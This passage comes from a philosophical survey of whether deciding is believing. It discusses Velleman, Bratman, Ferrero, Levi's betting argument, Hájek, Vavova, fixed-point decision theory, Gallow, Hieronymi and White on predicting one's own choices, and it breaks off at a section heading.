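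Their answer also relies heavily on what is up to the agent. They say the answer to "Will I have the salad?" is whatever the woman says it is, so she has no independent fact to discover. The same seems true when the patient asks whether he will recover. Yet recovering is not something he does, and it would be odd to say that he decides to get better.

Antill treats the two cases alike. In his dissertation he argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, one ought to believe whatever would be best if it were true. He calls a reason "pragmatic" if it shows that holding a belief would be good, and "optimistic" if it shows that what one believes would be good. Only optimistic reasons help in the patient's case. Once the patient sees that his recovery depends on what he expects, he can settle whether he will recover by considering whether recovery would be good. In doing so he decides what is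 to be true, which Antill regards as a way of finding out what is true.

It follows that a patient who expects to stay ill, and does, has made an epistemic mistake, even though his belief was true and he had good evidence for it once he held it. This is hard to accept, because he got nothing wrong about the world. It seems more natural to say that he let himself down by missing a chance to get better.

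Setiya's answer is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people generally need prior evidence for their beliefs, but that intentions are sometimes exempt, perhaps when the person knows how to do what she intends. If she acts as she intended and knows how to do it, the truth of her belief is to her credit. The woman knows how to order lunch, so she is exempt. The patient doesn't know how to recover, nobody knows how to give a card a colour by thinking about it, and James's climber, who has never made such a leap, probably doesn't know how to make it. Setiya can therefore reject the beliefs in all three cases while allowing ordinary decisions, which makes his answer the best reply to the comparison with faith. But the woman knows how to order both dishes, so Setiya also needs her practical reasons to explain which one she should expect to order.

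Marušić and Hieronymi both ask less of the agent than Velleman does. Marušić thinks she need not know that her intention will be effective, as long as she knows that carrying it out is up to her, and he applies this to difficult actions. Hieronymi suggests that people have a default entitlement to rely on their own agency. Until something shows that she is wrong, the woman may go from her reasons for having the salad to a view of the future in which she has it, without first checking how reliable she is. This entitlement would also cover people who have never thought about their own record, including children. But someone who shares Grice's worry could grant the entitlement and still deny that what Hieronymi calls a view of the future is a belief.

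Choices made for no reason are harder for all these accounts to explain. Suppose a shopper faces two identical tins of soup and takes the one on the left. She knows how to take either and has no reason to prefer the left one. Her action is sensible, because a person may choose either of two equally good options. Beliefs do not seem to work like that, since on the usual view a person may believe something only if her reasons favour it over its denial. Marušić and Schwenkler allow that an intention can rest on practical reasoning even when the agent says she acted "for no reason", and the shopper did have a reason to take a tin. But that reason does not support the belief that she will take the left one any more than the belief that she will take the right one.

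## How a decision rules out the alternatives

On Tuesday the tennis player decides to throw Saturday's match. On Wednesday she accepts her sister's invitation to lunch on Sunday, when the winner of the match will be playing in the final. She also turns down her coach's offer of an extra session on returning left-handed serves like her friend's. She has stopped planning for a win, although her knee and her friend's game haven't changed since Monday.

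Hieronymi describes deciding as answering a yes-or-no question, so that giving one answer rules out the other. A person can decide without having pictured the future she is turning down. Similarly, someone who works out that twice two is four rules out its being anything else, and it is hard to know what picturing that would involve.

### Excluding beliefs and excluding options

If the player's decision to lose is a belief that she will lose, it rules out winning because she knows that she cannot do both, and so cannot consistently believe that she will win. She accepts the lunch invitation because she believes she will lose, just as she might take an umbrella because she believed it was going to rain.

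But in March she also believed that she would lose, and she could still try to win. In June she no longer considers trying. A cognitivist can reply that the two beliefs have different contents. In June she expects to lose on purpose, which is incompatible with trying to win. The cognitivist still has to explain why this belief should stop her from trying, since people often fail to do what they expected to do. Velleman answers that she wants to know what she is doing.

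Bratman's explanation does not require her to believe that she will lose. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in over time. The player's plan to lose on Saturday doesn't specify how. She has to add the steps she thinks are necessary and keep her plans consistent. Her intention therefore gives her a problem to solve, such as how to lose without the umpire noticing. It also provides what *The Stability of Intentions* calls a "filter of admissibility on options". Serving double faults in the third set passes this filter, but practising to win does not, so she doesn't weigh it against the other options.

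The filter can work even if she doubts that she will succeed. The lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* report Bratman's example of someone who intends to stop at the store on his way home but does not believe that he will, perhaps because he knows he is absent-minded. He can still rule out taking a bus that doesn't pass the store. The filter also works when nothing favoured the chosen option beforehand. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options. If double faults and shots into the net are equally good ways of losing, the player can settle on double faults and plan accordingly.

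However, the filter does not fully explain why she accepts her sister's invitation. It excludes plans that conflict with losing, but it doesn't justify relying on losing. Suppose her friend has been playing so badly that the player doubts she can lose. She would still turn down the extra practice, but she would be wise to keep Sunday free. If she accepts the invitation, she takes for granted that she will lose, which looks like a belief. Bratman's theory better explains why she drops the rival options, while the belief theory better explains why she bases further plans on the one she has chosen.

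### Velleman's account of the open future

Velleman also tries to explain why the question seems open before the person decides. Suppose the woman in the café has not yet ordered. If she affirmed that she would have the salad, or that she would have the lasagne, she would have that dish and her statement would be true. The two statements are incompatible, because she will have only one lunch. Velleman (1989) says in *Epistemic freedom* that a person in this position is free to affirm either one "without risk of being wrong".

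Only the statement she affirms will be true, and her freedom covers only expectations that would lead her to act as expected. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Velleman accepts the odd result that people cannot decide on an act they already have an overwhelming motive to perform. For example, a starving woman could not decide to eat, since expecting not to eat would not stop her from eating.

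Evidence about what a person is going to do does not remove her freedom. Velleman adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient. Suppose the nurse takes patients wherever the doctor says, and he has always sent patients like this one to the operating theatre. His total evidence, including the evidence about what he will say, shows that the patient is going to the theatre. But his evidence that the nurse obeys him shows that he would also be right if he said "the X-ray room". Velleman concludes that the doctor may contradict what his total evidence shows, and that people are in the same position when it comes to their own next acts.

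The last step is Velleman's explanation of why people feel that nothing has yet determined what they will do. In a passage that Holton quotes, Velleman distinguishes two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not necessitate one outcome. It is epistemically open if they do not necessitate one way of describing the outcome correctly. The woman could correctly say either that she will have the salad or that she will have the lasagne. Velleman thinks that people mistake this freedom to say either for a causally open future.

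### What follows about determinism

Epistemic freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Suppose that by breakfast the past and the laws had fixed that the woman would expect to eat the salad and would eat it. It could still be true that if she had expected to eat the lasagne, she would have been right. Similarly, a lift would have gone to the fifth floor if a passenger had pressed five, even if the past made it inevitable that he would press three.

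Causal openness can also exist without epistemic freedom. If nothing determines whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, the outcome is causally open, but anyone who says it will decay may be wrong.

Velleman's argument challenges the claim that determinism must be false because the future feels open to someone who is deciding. If epistemic freedom produces that feeling, people could have it even in a deterministic world. The argument does not show whether determinism is true, and Velleman says only that we *may* lack the freedom we seem to have. He also offers epistemic freedom only as a potential explanation of the feeling, so someone could agree that the woman is epistemically free and still hold that the future feels open to her because it is open.

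As a consequence of his view, Velleman also suggests treating judgments of moral responsibility like judgments about colour. On the projectivist view he has in mind, someone who calls a tomato red attributes to it something that comes from her own way of seeing it, and someone who calls a person responsible does something similar.

Holton asks whether Velleman's claim could be rephrased if intentions are not beliefs. One could say that the woman would have whichever lunch she decided on. That is true, but it describes the effects of her decisions and no longer uses a freedom to believe to explain her feeling. So Velleman's explanation of the feeling seems to depend on his view of decisions.

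### Fernandes on freedom and ignorance

In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, the philosopher Alison Fernandes compares Velleman's explanation of why people seem free with two others. In her example, Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. For Velleman, Tamsin's decision to go to bed is a belief that she will go, and the belief helps to cause her to go. For James Joyce and Jenann Ismael, the decision is a belief about the decision itself. Tamsin decides to go to bed by believing that she decides to, much as someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". On the third account, built from the work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, Tamsin seems free partly because she does not know what she will decide.

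Velleman, Joyce and Ismael think that if someone reliable tells Tamsin she will go to bed, she can believe it and still sensibly deliberate about whether to go, but on the ignorance account she cannot. Levi goes further and denies that she can assign any probability to her options while deliberating, but Fernandes rejects that stronger condition.

Fernandes has two objections to the accounts that identify decisions with beliefs. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She believes him, and because she tends to do what she expects to do, she goes, though she would otherwise have stayed up. She knows that her belief is self-fulfilling, and that believing she would take a bath would have been self-fulfilling too. So she has epistemic freedom over a belief that she formed by taking someone's word, and epistemic freedom cannot be what is special about decisions. Velleman could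 add that a decision must come from a desire for its fulfilment. But Fernandes points out that a desire for something does not justify believing it will happen, and Velleman was trying to explain the appearance of freedom by what people are justified in believing.

Fernandes's other objection is that we have no licence to believe ahead of the evidence. In one example, Tamsin finds out what her son Carlo expects for Christmas and buys it, whatever it is. Fernandes thinks that even if Carlo knew this, he would not be justified in simply believing that he was going to get a toy bear.

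She suspects that these accounts rely on an unexplained ability to believe at will. Raamy is so stubborn about acting as he expects to that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he expected to. But he knows he is too frightened even to form that expectation, so he does not feel free to swim. Velleman could reply that an expectation only adds to motives a person already has, and that Raamy has no motive for swimming. But a large prize would give him one, and the difficulty would remain. Knowing that a belief would come true if he formed it does not make someone feel free unless he also seems to himself able to form it. Yet if decisions are beliefs, someone who seems to himself able to form different beliefs at will already seems to himself able to make different decisions, which leaves nothing for epistemic freedom to explain.

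Fernandes prefers a modest version of the ignorance account, on which Tamsin may think one option likelier as long as her beliefs do not rule out the others. She does not defend it in full, and she says that ignorance is only part of the explanation. A case of Hieronymi's shows that ignorance is not enough for openness. A person has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever she decides. She doesn't know whether she will become ill, but this is not open to her in the way that lunch is. Hieronymi thinks that a decision requires a future that is open in the sense that it depends on the decision, and that a person can regard such a future as certain if she is certain how she will decide. If that is right, ignorance is not necessary for this kind of openness either.

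### Deciding today to spill ink tomorrow

The woman in the café acts almost immediately. The tennis player decides four days ahead, and by Saturday she may see things differently. Velleman contrasted such decisions with lighting a fuse, after which the explosion follows without further action by the person who lit it. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, develops the contrast with a philosopher who is to lecture tomorrow on intentional action and realises that spilling ink on purpose would illustrate her main claim.

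She could take a pill that will give her convulsions during the lecture, so that her arm hits the inkpot. In that case spilling the ink will not be something she does, and changing her mind overnight will not prevent it. She could instead hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink. She will then choose to spill it, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the lecture, and she may do it reluctantly. Or she could decide today to spill the ink, and then spill it tomorrow because it still seems worthwhile. Ferrero thinks she acts out of her decision only in this last case, since she governs her conduct on both days by the merits of spilling the ink.

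Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has resolved never to gamble again. When he next has the chance, he finds that the resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from gambling. If so, it is hard to see how his decision has any influence.

On Velleman's account, the philosopher's desire for self-knowledge gives her an extra motive to spill the ink. Ferrero objects that she would have this motive even if spilling the ink no longer seemed worthwhile. If she arrived to find a new white carpet in the lecture room, she would still have the extra motive to spill the ink, and it would influence her much as the hired killer does, though less drastically. If she could still see that spilling the ink was a good idea, she wouldn't need the extra motive.

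But, as Velleman told Dancy, the desire concerns what the agent is doing at the time. If the philosopher sees the carpet and comes to expect that she will leave the inkpot alone, leaving it alone will satisfy that desire. So she doesn't have to ruin the carpet because of what she believed yesterday, but that belief can influence her only if she still holds it when the lecture begins.

Bratman appeals to habits and dispositions that make people tend not to reconsider their decisions. Ferrero worries that if these dispositions also produced the act, carrying out a decision would be like yawning, which happens by itself unless one stops it, though he does not attribute that view to Bratman. Ferrero's own explanation appeals to memory. The philosopher remembers what she judged yesterday, namely that she should spill the ink, as well as the fact that she judged it, and she can accept that judgment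 without working through the reasons again. Sartre's gambler overlooks this when he treats his resolution only as an event in his past.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes deciding in advance as a way of dividing the work of deliberation over time. He argues that a decision gives the later self a defeasible "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason to set other considerations aside rather than simply another consideration in favour of the act.

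Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, also thinks that Velleman gives decisions about the future too small a role. On Velleman's view, such decisions help people choose among things they were already inclined to do. Ferrero thinks decisions also make new kinds of activity possible. For example, a person building an arch lays each stone for the sake of the whole. The arch may collapse if she stops before placing the keystone, so she needs to be able to count on herself to finish.

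### Whether a belief can close a question that stays open

Saying that a decision closes a question may mean that the person will not raise it again, or that she can reasonably count on doing what she decided. To separate these, Ferrero imagines that all the reasons for spilling the ink are obvious to the lecturer whenever she thinks about it. She could ask herself every hour whether to spill it and always give the same answer. Although she keeps raising the question, she can still count on spilling the ink and order a spare inkpot, because she is entitled to expect her reasons, and her ability to appreciate them, to stay the same.

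A belief can close a question in this second way. On Wednesday the tennis player can accept her sister's invitation even though she might reconsider the match on Thursday. But her confidence depends on her expecting not to change her mind, so it resembles the belief that Grice thought people infer from the state of their will more than it resembles a belief that is itself the decision.

In *Determining the Future*, Soteriou identifies another way decisions differ from ordinary beliefs. If the player believes that the tide will come in at six, she should not drop that belief unless her evidence changes. But she thinks she is free to change her mind about the match and start planning on a win without any new evidence, even though changing her mind would change her evidence about what she will do. So even while she plans on losing, the match remains open to her until she has played it.

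Soteriou concludes that the player plans on the assumption that she will lose, and that she has to make this assumption true by acting. He denies that it is a prediction, even one that she will lose because she predicts it. Someone who has only made a prediction can wait for the event to happen. The player has to remember to lose, which is different from remembering that she decided to lose, since she could still remember the decision years after the match.

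Velleman can accept much of this. If on Thursday the player came to expect to win, she would probably be right, so she is still epistemically free to expect to win instead of expecting to lose. The ignorance account has more trouble explaining Thursday, when she takes it for granted that she will lose but the match still seems open to her.

But the desire for self-knowledge gives the player no more reason to keep her expectation until Saturday than it gave the woman in the café to keep hers. A cognitivist could explain why the player does not reconsider on Thursday by borrowing Bratman's idea that people tend to leave settled questions alone, since they can do this with beliefs as well as plans. If she does reconsider, she may decide again to lose because her friend still needs the points. In that case a practical reason sustains her belief, as Marušić and Schwenkler would expect, and the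 belief's being self-fulfilling does not explain why she keeps it.

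## Predicting an act while still deciding on it

While the woman in the café is choosing, she does not yet believe that she will have the salad. On Velleman's view, if she did, she would already have decided. But she might think it 70 per cent likely, since she knows that heavy lunches make her sleepy. Philosophers call a degree of belief like this a credence. Some deny that a person can sensibly have any credence about whether she will do something while she is still deciding. The dispute matters to the view that deciding is believing. If the woman's credence can rise from 70 to 100 per cent as she thinks, anyone who holds that view has to say when the rise is a decision and when it is only a prediction.

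### Levi and the betting argument

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. The strong thesis is that she should not assign a probability to any particular option, although she can be certain that she will take one of them. Wolfgang Spohn argued for something like the strong thesis in 1977.

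The argument for the strong thesis relies on measuring credences by bets. If someone would pay up to 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, we can take it that they are 40 per cent confident of rain. The method works because buying the ticket doesn't affect the weather.

Suppose the woman values the lasagne at 10 and the salad at 10.2, in the same units as her winnings and losses from betting. Without a bet, she would order the salad. A friend offers her a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if she orders the lasagne. The lasagne with the bet is worth 10 − 0.4 + 1 = 10.6, the salad without the bet is worth 10.2, and the salad with the bet is worth 9.8. She should therefore take the bet and order the lasagne. The bet that was supposed to measure how likely she was to order the lasagne has changed her order.

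The odds don't reveal her confidence either. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, attributes to Spohn and Levi the point that willingness to bet on an option depends on the net gain from the bet and the value of the option. The woman should accept any bet on the lasagne that would gain her more than 0.2, the amount by which she prefers the salad. She should pay 9.7 for a bet that pays 10, though paying that much for an ordinary bet would suggest she was at least 97 per cent confident of winning. But she should refuse to pay 0.04 for a bet that pays 0.1, which has the same odds as the bet she accepted earlier.

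Levi himself uses a bet on the option the person prefers. If a bet that pays 1 when the woman orders the salad costs 0.99, buying the bet and ordering the salad is worth 10.21, more than any alternative. This combination is best at any price below 1. So if her credence matches the price she would pay, she must be certain that she will order the salad. By the weak thesis, the lasagne is then no longer one of her options. This reasoning applies to every choice, so nobody would ever have an option that it would be irrational to take. Principles of rational choice are meant to select the better options from a wider set, but there would be no worse options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the woman should have credences about her options.

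Levi thinks a deliberator could, without contradiction, have credences about her own act that had nothing to do with how she would bet, but that they would be useless to her in deliberating. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees that they would be useless. Suppose someone wondering whether to get up thinks she will probably stay in bed. If she treated this as a reason to get up, getting up would undermine that reason. It doesn't seem to be a reason to stay in bed either, since she thinks it is up to her whether the prediction comes true.

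### Whether the bet measures belief

Rabinowicz objects, in a passage that Levi quotes, that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. The woman might be happy to take the bet and order the lasagne, but wary of taking the bet alone if she doubted she would then order the lasagne. Levi replies that if she is deliberating, ordering the lasagne with the bet is one of her options, and she should be sure she will do it if she chooses it. If she lacks that control, she can bet on what she will order as she would bet on the weather, but then she isn't deliberating about it.

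This seems right about the woman in the café, but it doesn't address the assumption that a credence must show up in her bets. A warm thermometer heats a drop of cold water and so gives a false reading, but the water still had a temperature before it was measured. Similarly, the woman may have had a credence that the bet was unsuited to measure.

In his 2002 reply to Levi, James Joyce similarly argued that Levi relied on a faulty model of how to measure belief. He also disagreed with Levi about freedom. He held that a person can see herself as entirely free to order the salad only if she believes that deciding to order it will cause her to order it, and that she cannot reach a deliberate decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. In his view, these beliefs help to explain how her act comes about but do not help to make it rational.

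Joyce followed Anscombe and Velleman in treating a person's beliefs about her own decisions as self-fulfilling, and he used this to explain why probabilities for one's own acts seem paradoxical. The woman's credence of 70 per cent describes how her deliberation stood at the time. It doesn't limit her choice, though it can seem to, because if she became certain that she was deciding on the lasagne, that belief would be true too. She therefore doesn't have to defer to her earlier credence as she would to a weather forecast.

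Joyce can therefore agree with Levi that the woman shouldn't consult her credence about what she will order when working out what to order. But Levi denies that she can have such a credence while she is deciding, and Joyce thinks she must form beliefs of this kind in order to decide. Someone who thinks deciding is believing has good reason to side with Joyce, since on that view deliberation ends in a belief about what one will do.

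### Credences that disappear during deliberation

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends having credences about one's own options and rejects the main arguments against it, including the betting argument. He also worries about gaps, which are propositions to which a person cannot rationally assign any credence. If Levi is right, people have such gaps whenever they deliberate rationally. Hájek thinks these gaps would damage the foundations of Bayesian theory, which represents a rational person's beliefs by probabilities that change with her evidence.

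Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several objections to Levi's view that you can't have a credence about an act while you are deciding whether to do it. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will have red wine tonight. If Levi is right, your credence vanishes when you begin to deliberate and reappears when you have chosen. His view also rules out credences about other things. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether she will worry. It also seems odd that onlookers can have a credence about his choice when he can't, since he usually knows more about it than they do.

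Liu and Price answer that gaps in an agent's credences are common and harmless because updating takes time, and they regard deliberation as a kind of updating about what one is going to do. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and now she is walking round the garden working out what it means. A constable would mislead his inspector if he reported that she is still 75 per cent confident. She is between credences, just as a satnav is between routes while it recalculates. She is in this state because she knows more than the constable, which answers the point about onlookers.

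They agree that one could say Marple still has her old credence, marked as under review, and they think much of the dispute is about how to use the word "credence". But they believe Levi is right in one sense, and they attribute this to what philosophers call the transparency of one's own mind. To find out whether I believe it is raining, I normally consider the weather rather than myself.

This answer suits the view that deciding is believing, since on that view the woman in the café is updating a belief about what she will order. But Marple is reviewing her old credence because she has new evidence about the butler. The woman may have learned nothing new about herself, and may just be considering the two o'clock meeting as a reason to have the salad. If practical reasons can support a belief about what one will do, as Marušić and Schwenkler claim, her case is like Marple's. If they can't,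 it is unclear why thinking about the meeting should suspend a credence based on how she usually behaves.

### Vavova's reply to Hájek

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek has missed the reason people are drawn to Levi's thesis. She thinks the problem appears when an action is difficult. In a case she takes from Marušić, a man considering running a marathon has kept about 30 per cent of his past exercise resolutions. If he believes that he will stick to the training, he seems to go against his evidence. If he accepts that he probably won't, it is hard to see how he could sincerely resolve to do it. Yet people make such resolutions when they marry or try to stop smoking.

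Vavova compares a runner who might give up training with a disciplined runner whose only obstacle is a lottery for places, which she has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Their odds are the same, so a bookmaker should treat them alike. But it is up to the first runner whether he gives up training, whereas the second can't decide to win the lottery. If he thought about his training as she thinks about the lottery, he would be making a factual mistake about what is up to him, and the mistake might cause him to fail.

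Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not prevent it. The runner should not ignore his record, because it shows that the training will be hard and that he may need help. She suggests two ways of avoiding a gap in his credences. He could accept that the chance of success is 30 per cent but be more than 30 per cent confident that he will succeed, because success is up to him. This breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or he could treat his record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and be less sure that 30 per cent is the right figure.

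The second suggestion is easier to accept, since a man's past resolutions are a less reliable guide than the rules of a lottery. But it may not give him enough confidence to resolve to run. Neither suggestion helps much with the choice between red and white wine, which Vavova considers too easy to raise her problem. On her view, deliberation has a special effect on how people should use evidence about themselves, but this doesn't establish Levi's claim that they should have no credences about their options.

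### Actions as fixed points

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), a proposal from research on artificial agents, takes the link between deciding and believing further than Velleman does. Most decision theories start with a list of actions and use the agent's beliefs to choose among them. In FixDT, the agent has no such list, only beliefs, some of which help to make themselves true. For example, an engineer could wire a robot's motor to start when the robot is confident enough that it will start. The robot would then start the motor by coming to believe that the motor was going to start.

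Let *p* be the woman's credence that she will order the salad, and let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she will order it if she has that credence. A credence about tomorrow's weather makes no difference to the weather, so in that case *f* would have the same value whatever *p* was. FixDT first requires that a credence not undermine itself. The chance that results from having it should equal the credence:

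*p* = *f*(*p*)

A credence that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of *f*. At least one exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that the chance never jumps when the credence changes slightly.

Suppose that *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the woman's credence is 0.6, the chance that she will order the salad is 3(0.36) − 2(0.216) = 0.648, so her credence is too low. If she raises it to 0.648, the chance becomes about 0.716. Further corrections take her to about 0.803, then 0.899, and on towards 1. If she begins at 0.4, the same process takes her to 0.352 and on towards 0. A credence of exactly 0.5 is correct, but after any small change, further corrections would move it towards 0 or 1.

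FixDT's second rule is to adopt the fixed point with the highest expected value. With the lasagne worth 10 and the salad 10.2, the fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1 are worth 10, 10.1 and 10.2 respectively. The woman should therefore be certain that she will have the salad, and if she is, she will have it. Antill's view of self-fulfilling beliefs gives the same result.

A woman who begins at 0.4 and keeps correcting her credence will end up with the lasagne, even though she prefers the salad. To follow the second rule, she has to compare all three fixed points and adopt the best, and comparing possible futures and settling on the best is what we would ordinarily call deciding. FixDT specifies which belief she should have but not how she comes to have it. Fernandes's suspicion that Velleman relies on an ability to believe at will applies here too.

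FixDT also does not explain why *f* takes the form it does, whereas Velleman at least appeals to the desire to know what one is doing. In FixDT, *f* could equally describe a patient whose recovery depends on how confident he is of recovering. The theory would treat his recovery as it treats her order, because it has no separate category of action. Anyone who thinks that ordering lunch is an action and recovering is not will need to add that distinction to the theory.

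It can also be hard to learn what one controls. Suppose the woman wrongly thinks that the chance of her ordering the salad is always half her credence that she will. On her theory, the only fixed point is 0, so she expects to have the lasagne, and has it. Both her theory and the true one predict this outcome, so it doesn't reveal her mistake. As long as she adopts only credences that she thinks are fixed points, she will never discover that she could have had the salad. Fixed points that repel nearby credences, like the one at 0.5, also seem hard to learn from experience. The people who developed the proposal are pessimistic about it partly because of these problems.

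### Control over a credence without control over the fact

One could read *f* as describing what the woman's credence causes, or only what tends to accompany it. A case in *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) shows why the difference matters. You may take one of two boxes. Yesterday, someone very reliable predicted your choice and put $100 in both boxes if they predicted you would take the left one, or $10 in both if they predicted you would take the right one.

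As you become more inclined to take the left-hand box, you should become more confident that there is $100 in it. But whether the money is there is already settled. Gallow thinks that controlling your credence gives you the illusion of controlling the money. He defends causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best results. Here it gives both boxes the same value. If you are 60 per cent confident of taking the left-hand box, each box is worth 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $10 = $64. If you are 90 per cent confident, each is worth $91. Your credence about your own choice affects both values equally, so it gives you no reason to prefer either box. This supports Levi's claim that such credences do not help one to choose, at least in this case, but it also suggests that having them does no harm.

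Gallow mainly discusses foreknowledge, by which he means information about future events that those events have caused. It might come from a time traveller or a crystal ball. If the woman had foreknowledge of her lunch, her eating the salad would cause her belief that she would eat it. For Velleman, the belief instead causes the eating. An ordinary prediction, which a friend might base on her past lunches, needs neither causal connection.

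Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problems for causal decision theory. He also warns that people should not always take their foreknowledge for granted when they deliberate. The warning seems sensible for the tennis player. Suppose an oracle tells her in March that she will lose. If she treats this as settled when deciding whether to try, she may conclude that trying would waste effort. But the oracle may have foreseen a defeat that happens only because she doesn't try.

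### Certainty before deciding

In her paper for the Aristotelian Society's meeting in May 2026, Hieronymi goes further than Hájek. She thinks a person can be *certain* that she will do something and still have to decide to do it. She argues against the idea, descended from Kant, that people predict from one standpoint and decide from another. On this view, someone who regards part of her future as certain cannot properly decide about it without changing standpoint.

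In one of Hieronymi's examples, a student volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. But for her to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists have to make her *decide* to walk. Predicting that she will decide is not the same as deciding, and when she decides, it will be for a reason she sees to walk, such as the sunshine.

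Hieronymi denies that a person must forget a prediction about her own act in order to decide on it. She points to "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they think they have good reason to do. A man may be certain that he will marry his partner, for instance, and it would be unreasonable for him not to decide to. An opponent could say that he is certain only because he has already decided, so Hieronymi also describes someone who is considering adopting a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend and agrees. But she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, and she has not decided. As she comes to see them that way, she does not need to set the prediction aside, and it may well seem more convincing.

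In another example, a person who struggles to exercise pays the neuroscientists to make her decide to take a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she changes her mind and sits down on the couch, still confident that they will make her decide to go. At 7:30 she thinks she might as well go. Hieronymi finds it unnatural to insist that she must have lost her confidence just before deciding.

If Hieronymi is right, even Levi's weak thesis is too strong, since the person on the couch no longer regards staying there as a serious possibility. Levi could reply that the person therefore has only one option. Hieronymi would say that staying is still an option in the sense that matters, because what happens depends on what the person decides. Hieronymi's reply seems better when someone is certain only because she knows what she will find convincing. It is less clearly right about the chip, because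 if the neuroscientists would override any reason for staying on the couch, it is doubtful that the outcome depends on the person's deliberation in the ordinary way, even though her decision helps bring it about.

Hieronymi replaces the two standpoints with the two questions from her match example, whether one will lose and whether to lose. Her cases are hard for strong cognitivism to explain. The person considering adoption already believes that she will adopt the child, so she can't first come to believe it when she decides to adopt.

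A strong cognitivist could answer that when she decides to adopt the child, she forms a second belief, with a different content from the one she got from her friend. Velleman's definition allows this, because an intention represents itself as self-fulfilling and the earlier belief doesn't. The strong cognitivist could instead say, with Marušić and Schwenkler, that she keeps the same belief but now holds it for practical reasons, much as a student who took a theorem on trust has new grounds for believing it after working through the proof. This second answer seems to describe the adoption more naturally, but it gives up the claim that deciding is always forming a belief. Weak cognitivists can accept the cases as they stand, since they hold only that anyone who intends to adopt the child believes that she will.

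### When a prediction may enter a plan

White's paper is about what Hieronymi calls unhappy cases, in which people predict that they will not do what they think they should. Suppose you ought to ring your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know from experience that you would say something cruel. White thinks it may be right to send an email instead. Levi accepts that his argument does not rule this out. It concerns predictions about the choice you are making now, and what you would say on the phone is a later choice.

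Marušić offers a different objection, which is that if you use evidence to settle something that is up to you, you evade the decision and treat it as though it were not yours. White replies that you can accept responsibility for what you would say and still recognise that you can't settle it now, because you would probably abandon any resolution you made.

But White does not think that predicting your own failure always justifies doing the next best thing. In his example, Pierre has promised nothing, but a friend has trusted him with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. If he is right about himself, this is better than revealing it later for no benefit. His reasoning still looks like an excuse for giving in to temptation, and White thinks it would be one even if Pierre told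 the secret to cheer somebody up.

White explains the difference between the two cases by comparing the best plan, the second-best plan and the failure that the person fears. A reason for preferring the second-best plan to the failure counts only if it doesn't also favour the second-best plan over the best one. Your reason for sending the email counts because you want to spare your mother's feelings, and a kind phone call would spare them too. Pierre's reason for telling the secret doesn't count because he wants to become popular, which also favours telling the secret over keeping it, and his duty to his friend already outweighs that reason. White calls this a constraint against opportunism. People may limit the damage their faults will do, but they may not use those faults to gain something they would otherwise have to give up.

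The constraint allows Pierre to reveal the secret now if he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do his friend much more harm. Hieronymi agrees but explains this slightly differently. She thinks that people making a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons they would act on if they could count on themselves. In her view, such cases are unhappy because people cannot count on themselves, which she regards as ordinary weakness of will.

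White is unsure whether his constraint is enough. A smoker who is trying to quit keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. She seems not to take her attempt seriously, even though she isn't exploiting her weakness to gain anything she ought to forgo. White suggests that when an act would help people succeed, such as throwing the packet away, they should perhaps give less weight to what they would lose by failing.

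In one of White's cases, a man named Green stands outside a police station. He thinks that he ought to confess to a serious crime, but that if he went in he would probably turn round and leave without saying a word. White argues that confessing may matter so much that Green should go in anyway. If Green goes in still expecting to lose his nerve, a cognitivist, who identifies deciding with believing, has to say that he has decided to enter the station but has not decided to confess. Someone who thinks a person can intend what he doubts he will do could say that Green has decided to confess.

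## Arguments that intending is believing

Cognitivists can describe Green without admitting that he intends something he doesn't expect to do, but that is not a reason to become a cognitivist. They have five general arguments for their view. Marušić and Schwenkler present three of them, from expression, planning and transparency, as inferences to the best explanation. In each, they start from something most noncognitivists accept and claim that identifying intention with belief explains it most simply. A noncognitivist can therefore reply by explaining the same thing equally well, and doesn't need to show that cognitivism is false. Levy takes this approach in *Why Cognitivism?* and concludes that we should suspend judgement until someone finds better arguments.

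### Expression

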